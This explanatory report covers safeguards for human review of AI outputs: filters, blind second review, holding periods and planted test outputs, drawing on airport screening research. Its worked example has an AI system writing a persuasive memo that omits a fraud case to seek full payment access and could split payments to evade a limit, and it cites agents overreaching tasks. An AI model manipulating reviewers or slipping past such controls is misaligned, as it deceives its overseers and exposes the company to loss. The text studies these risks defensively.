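A company could combine most of these safeguards in a single pipeline, but they affect each other. For example, a filter changes the mix of outputs that reviewers see, and a second reviewer means more people read the manipulative ones. It is easiest to follow one request first, then work out what happens across a thousand outputs.

### The payment memo, step by step

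The memo is a request for full access to the payment system. It attributes 90 late payments to the need for approval, mentions three companies that gave such access without problems, and omits a fourth that lost money to fraud.

1. Filter. An AI judge reads the memo, and no person sees anything yet. The company stores the original, the result and the judge's instructions. The judge passes the memo despite its flattery, as filters sometimes do.
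2. Restricted form. The system answers ten multiple-choice questions, and ten employees each compare one answer with the records. They find 60 late payments. Only 15 were waiting for approval, none of them over £5,000. The company records the answers and the findings, but the form misses anything nobody thought to ask.
3. First judgement. The finance manager sees the findings, the system's existing permissions and a one-line request. She can refuse, allow payments up to £5,000 or allow full access. She chooses £5,000 and writes down why. Her choice may still reflect a general trust in the system that its past work doesn't justify.
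4. Rewritten text. She now reads the memo's claims next to the results of the checks, with a note that the rewriting layer removed a compliment and two appeals to urgency. Nobody could check the claim about three other companies, but it impresses her, and she switches to full access. The log keeps both answers, her reason and the text she read. Rewriting has removed the pressure from the memo and left its most persuasive claim.
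5. Blind second review. A security engineer sees the findings and the system's activity logs, but neither the memo nor the finance manager's answers. Every request gets a second review, so he can't infer her verdict from being asked. He records £5,000 with his reasons, and the company takes the narrower of the two answers. An error in the findings could still mislead both of them.
6. Holding period. The request waits two business days while a clerk phones the finance director and works through the company's standing checks. One of these is to look for businesses that had trouble with similar access, and the clerk finds the fourth company. A manager who hasn't read the memo sees the verdicts and the checks, confirms the £5,000 limit and signs the record. The danger is that managers come to treat this as a formality.
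7. Action. An administrator sets the limit on a screen that states whom the system can pay, how much and until when. The company logs the setting and adds it to the system's other permissions. The system could still split a large payment into several small ones.

The last screen should describe a command's effects because people approve commands they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

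This one request has occupied sixteen people, none of whom read the original memo. That is reasonable for a decision a company makes a few times a year. For routine outputs, the company would probably keep only the filter and one or two reviewers.

### A thousand outputs

The numbers in this example are invented. A company reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are manipulative and 980 are sound. The filter catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980. Each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of approving a manipulative output. Two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both approve 19.5% of manipulative outputs, as in the fingerprint example.

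| Arrangement | Wrong approvals | Exposures to manipulative outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no filter | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 20 |
| Two reviewers, no filter | 20 × 0.195 = 3.9 | 40 |
| Filter and one reviewer | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 4 |
| Filter and two reviewers | 4 × 0.195 = 0.78 | 8 |

(An output needs both approvals when there are two reviewers. The rows with a filter leave out the 65 flagged outputs.)

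The last row looks excellent before counting what happens to the flagged outputs. If the company refuses them all, it adds no wrong approvals but loses 49 sound outputs. If a specialist reads them instead, there are 16 more exposures, for a total of 24.

If the specialist can approve outputs alone and wrongly clears 10% of the manipulative ones, that adds 1.6 wrong approvals, and the total rises from 0.78 to 2.38. A specialist no better than an ordinary reviewer would add 4.8, bringing the total to 5.58, almost as bad as having one reviewer and no filter.

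In general, this arrangement produces fewer wrong approvals than two reviewers without a filter only if the specialist clears less than 19.5% of the manipulative outputs they review, the share that the two reviewers would approve. At exactly 19.5%, both arrangements produce 3.9 wrong approvals, however many outputs the filter catches.

It is safer to let the specialist refuse outputs but not approve them. Anything the specialist clears goes to the two reviewers like any other output. If the specialist wrongly clears 10%, the total is about 1.1 when the specialist's errors are independent of the reviewers', and at most 2.38 when they all make the same mistakes. This adds about three exposures.

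The specialist has one advantage in that about a quarter of the flagged outputs are manipulative. But one person now sees 16 manipulative outputs, so limits on exposure matter most for this job.

### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Without a filter, adding a second reviewer cuts wrong approvals from 6 to 3.9 but doubles exposures from 20 to 40. Sending the second reviewer only what the first has approved would reduce exposures to 26, but the review would no longer be blind.

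Adding the second reviewer also leads the company to refuse more sound outputs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of them, with a correlation of 0.5 as in the fingerprint example, one reviewer without a filter refuses 98 sound outputs. Two reviewers with the filter refuse about 135, plus any flagged ones that the specialist holds back.

The filter causes a less obvious problem. It reduces manipulative outputs in the reviewers' queue from one in 50 to about one in 234, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report that students sorting images of blood cells missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones when only 10% were cancerous. Taking the majority view of seven students made this slightly worse, because most of them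 tended to miss the same cells. (Requiring both reviewers to approve avoids that particular trap, since an extra reviewer can only add refusals.)

The four outputs that get past the filter are probably also subtler than the 16 it caught. If rarity and subtlety together raised each reviewer's chance of being fooled from 0.3 to 0.5, both reviewers would approve 37.5% of these outputs, and wrong approvals would rise from 0.78 to 1.5. That is still well below the 3.9 without a filter.

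Real reviewers may be easier to fool than the example assumes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people using ordinary approval prompts approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) in which an AI agent overstepped its task. When a policy written by the user sorted the actions first, people approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them. The policy also changed which actions people saw, so the comparison can't show that sorting made them careless, though the result resembles the problem with the filter.

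### A better filter or more independent reviewers?

The next table shows wrong approvals with two reviewers, again leaving out whatever happens to the flagged outputs.

| Manipulative outputs caught by the filter | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.72 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

If the filter catches 18 outputs instead of 16, the number of wrong approvals halves. Making the reviewers' errors fully independent would reduce wrong approvals slightly more, but few companies could achieve that. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts wrong approvals by about a third. Improving the filter therefore looks like the better investment, as long as the specialist handles the flagged outputs well.

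*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food benefits. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, and 21 did if it flagged all of them. Raising the share of flagged errors that staff corrected from 60% to 100% had the same effect. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, at least 24 jurisdictions met the target in every version of the simulation. A company should therefore be reluctant to drop human review of outputs that its filter passes.

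Better detection often means more false alarms. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) measured how well AI judges spot different kinds of manipulation. GPT-5.4 missed 1% of commercial manipulation but wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless examples, a rate that would produce about 519 false flags in this pipeline. On emotional manipulation, it missed 14% and wrongly flagged 9%. The invented filter's false alarm rate of 5% is lower than both.

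Using several filters is another way to catch more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and all of them together found 93, because they missed partly different errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which pooling would probably increase. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The payment memo's missing fourth company is also an omission, and in the example a clerk found it through a standing check.

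### Planted threats at airports

A company can't calculate its false approval rate from its ordinary records, because an output that fooled every reviewer looks the same there as a sound one. Asking reviewers how sure they are won't help much. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people work with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks, and participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

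Airports get round this by planting threats. While a security officer (a screener) examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, a system adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to 1–4% of them. A screener who spots something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the threat removed. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

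The best evidence that scores on planted images reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught the items in 79% of these tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

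However, it takes many planted images to tell a good screener from a lucky one. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 images per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. Reliability follows the Spearman–Brown formula,

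R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where r is the reliability of one test and R is the reliability of a test k times as long.

Suppose a company plants 30 manipulative outputs among every 1,000 that a reviewer reads. If reviewers vary as much as screeners do, k is 30/125, or 0.24, and the reliability is 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of the differences between reviewers' scores would be due to chance. A reviewer who approved 9 of the 30 could have a true rate of false approvals between about 17% and 48%. The range for the average of a team of 20 would be far narrower, roughly 26% to 34%.

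### Why planted items flatter the reviewer

Screeners did better on planted images than in covert tests. One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 51 screeners judged that 34% of 600 images had a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

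The flaws mattered less than the choice of bag. The same researchers later tested 83 screeners and estimated that visual flaws raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point, while leaving out the simplest bags lowered it by about ten points (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a company should hide planted manipulation in long, complicated memos as well as short ones.

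Tests with planted errors can overstate how well automatic checks work too. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on AI-written answers to database questions. The checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the overall score stopped only 43.7% of the model's actual wrong answers.

Planted items also become less useful over time. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, yet detection rates rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners came to recognise the images. As the average detection rate passed 90%, screeners' scores became more similar, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images first.

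The airport had no usable figures for false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. To measure false alarms, a company should plant sound outputs as well as manipulative ones. The mix will affect how reviewers behave. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people labelled images on a medical labelling app. When the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers was raised from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

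Planting items doesn't replace a second reviewer either. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two independent readers with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, keeping the workload equal. Readers who saw planted targets made more detections but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling targets from harmless images. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a water bottle that appeared often did not help people find a rare gun. Planted memos with wrong figures can show that a reviewer is skimming, but they may not keep anyone alert to manipulation.

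Any extra alertness may be brief. In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason to spread planted outputs through the week instead of running one test a month.

Somebody also has to use the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that in every year it examined, airports had failed to send complete results from planted images to the national database. This limited the use of the results in training.

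### Finding out whether a reviewer has changed

The company needs a score from before the reviewer began reading the system's outputs, because a low score afterwards could mean that they were never good at the job, not that they have been compromised. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, shows that planted items can reveal a change over time. When screeners worked for up to an hour without a break, their detection rate fell during the session only if they examined many images per minute.

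The company can also ask reviewers to judge old outputs again. Some verdicts will change by chance, but those changes should go in both directions. Suppose a reviewer rejudges 60 old memos and changes 12 verdicts, 10 of them from refusal to approval. If both directions were equally likely, at least 10 of the 12 changes would be towards approval only about 2% of the time. A change in the company's rules could also explain the result, so the company should choose memos to which the same rules still apply. Reviewers may also remember their old answers, and the memos' false claims may seem truer on a second reading, so it is better to use each memo only once for this and correct its false claims afterwards.

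Neither method works if the whole team's judgement has shifted and the team also decides which answers are correct. Someone who hasn't read the system's outputs should set the answers from independent records. The company should then give the same planted outputs to its reviewers and to similar staff who have never worked with the system. Ideally, it would assign new reviewers at random, half to this system and half to another, and compare them after three months. Disagreement between the groups would prove little on its own, because experienced reviewers may have learned to recognise the system's tricks, so the company should check both groups against the known answers.

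If a reviewer seems to have changed, the company should move them to other work on full pay and have a colleague recheck everything they have approved since their last good test result. The tests measure only verdicts, so the company needs to check reviewers' beliefs separately and provide confidential care for their health.

### Safeguards compared

Nobody has counted how often each safeguard fails in AI review, so the last column gives the failure that seems most likely based on the cases.

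| Safeguard | Damage it limits | Evidence | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Wrong approvals and exposure | Good detection in tests, with very uneven false alarm rates | Whoever handles flagged outputs approves too many |
| Restricted form | Persuasion by the system | Mostly theory, plus one small experiment that rejected many true claims | Nobody asks the question that matters |
| Records first, with a logged verdict | Verdicts swayed by explanations | Forensic cases and experiments, none on AI review | Nobody examines the log |
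| Rewriting | Pressure and upsetting language | No measurable protection of mood in an experiment with 80 people | Caveats disappear and false claims stay |
| Blind second review | One reviewer's mistakes | The Mayfield case and simple probability | Both reviewers make the same mistake |
| Holding period | Harm from acting on a wrong approval | Little direct evidence, though corrections work quickly | Nobody checks anything during the wait |
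| Judging accuracy at first reading | False beliefs from repetition | Experiments with moderators and the public | The reviewer doesn't know the relevant fact |
| Exposure caps and rotation | Psychological injury | Surveys, but no test of a particular cap | A few specialists get most of the harmful material |
| Planted outputs | Unnoticed decline in judgement | Airport scores that predict covert-test results | Planted outputs are easier to catch than real ones |
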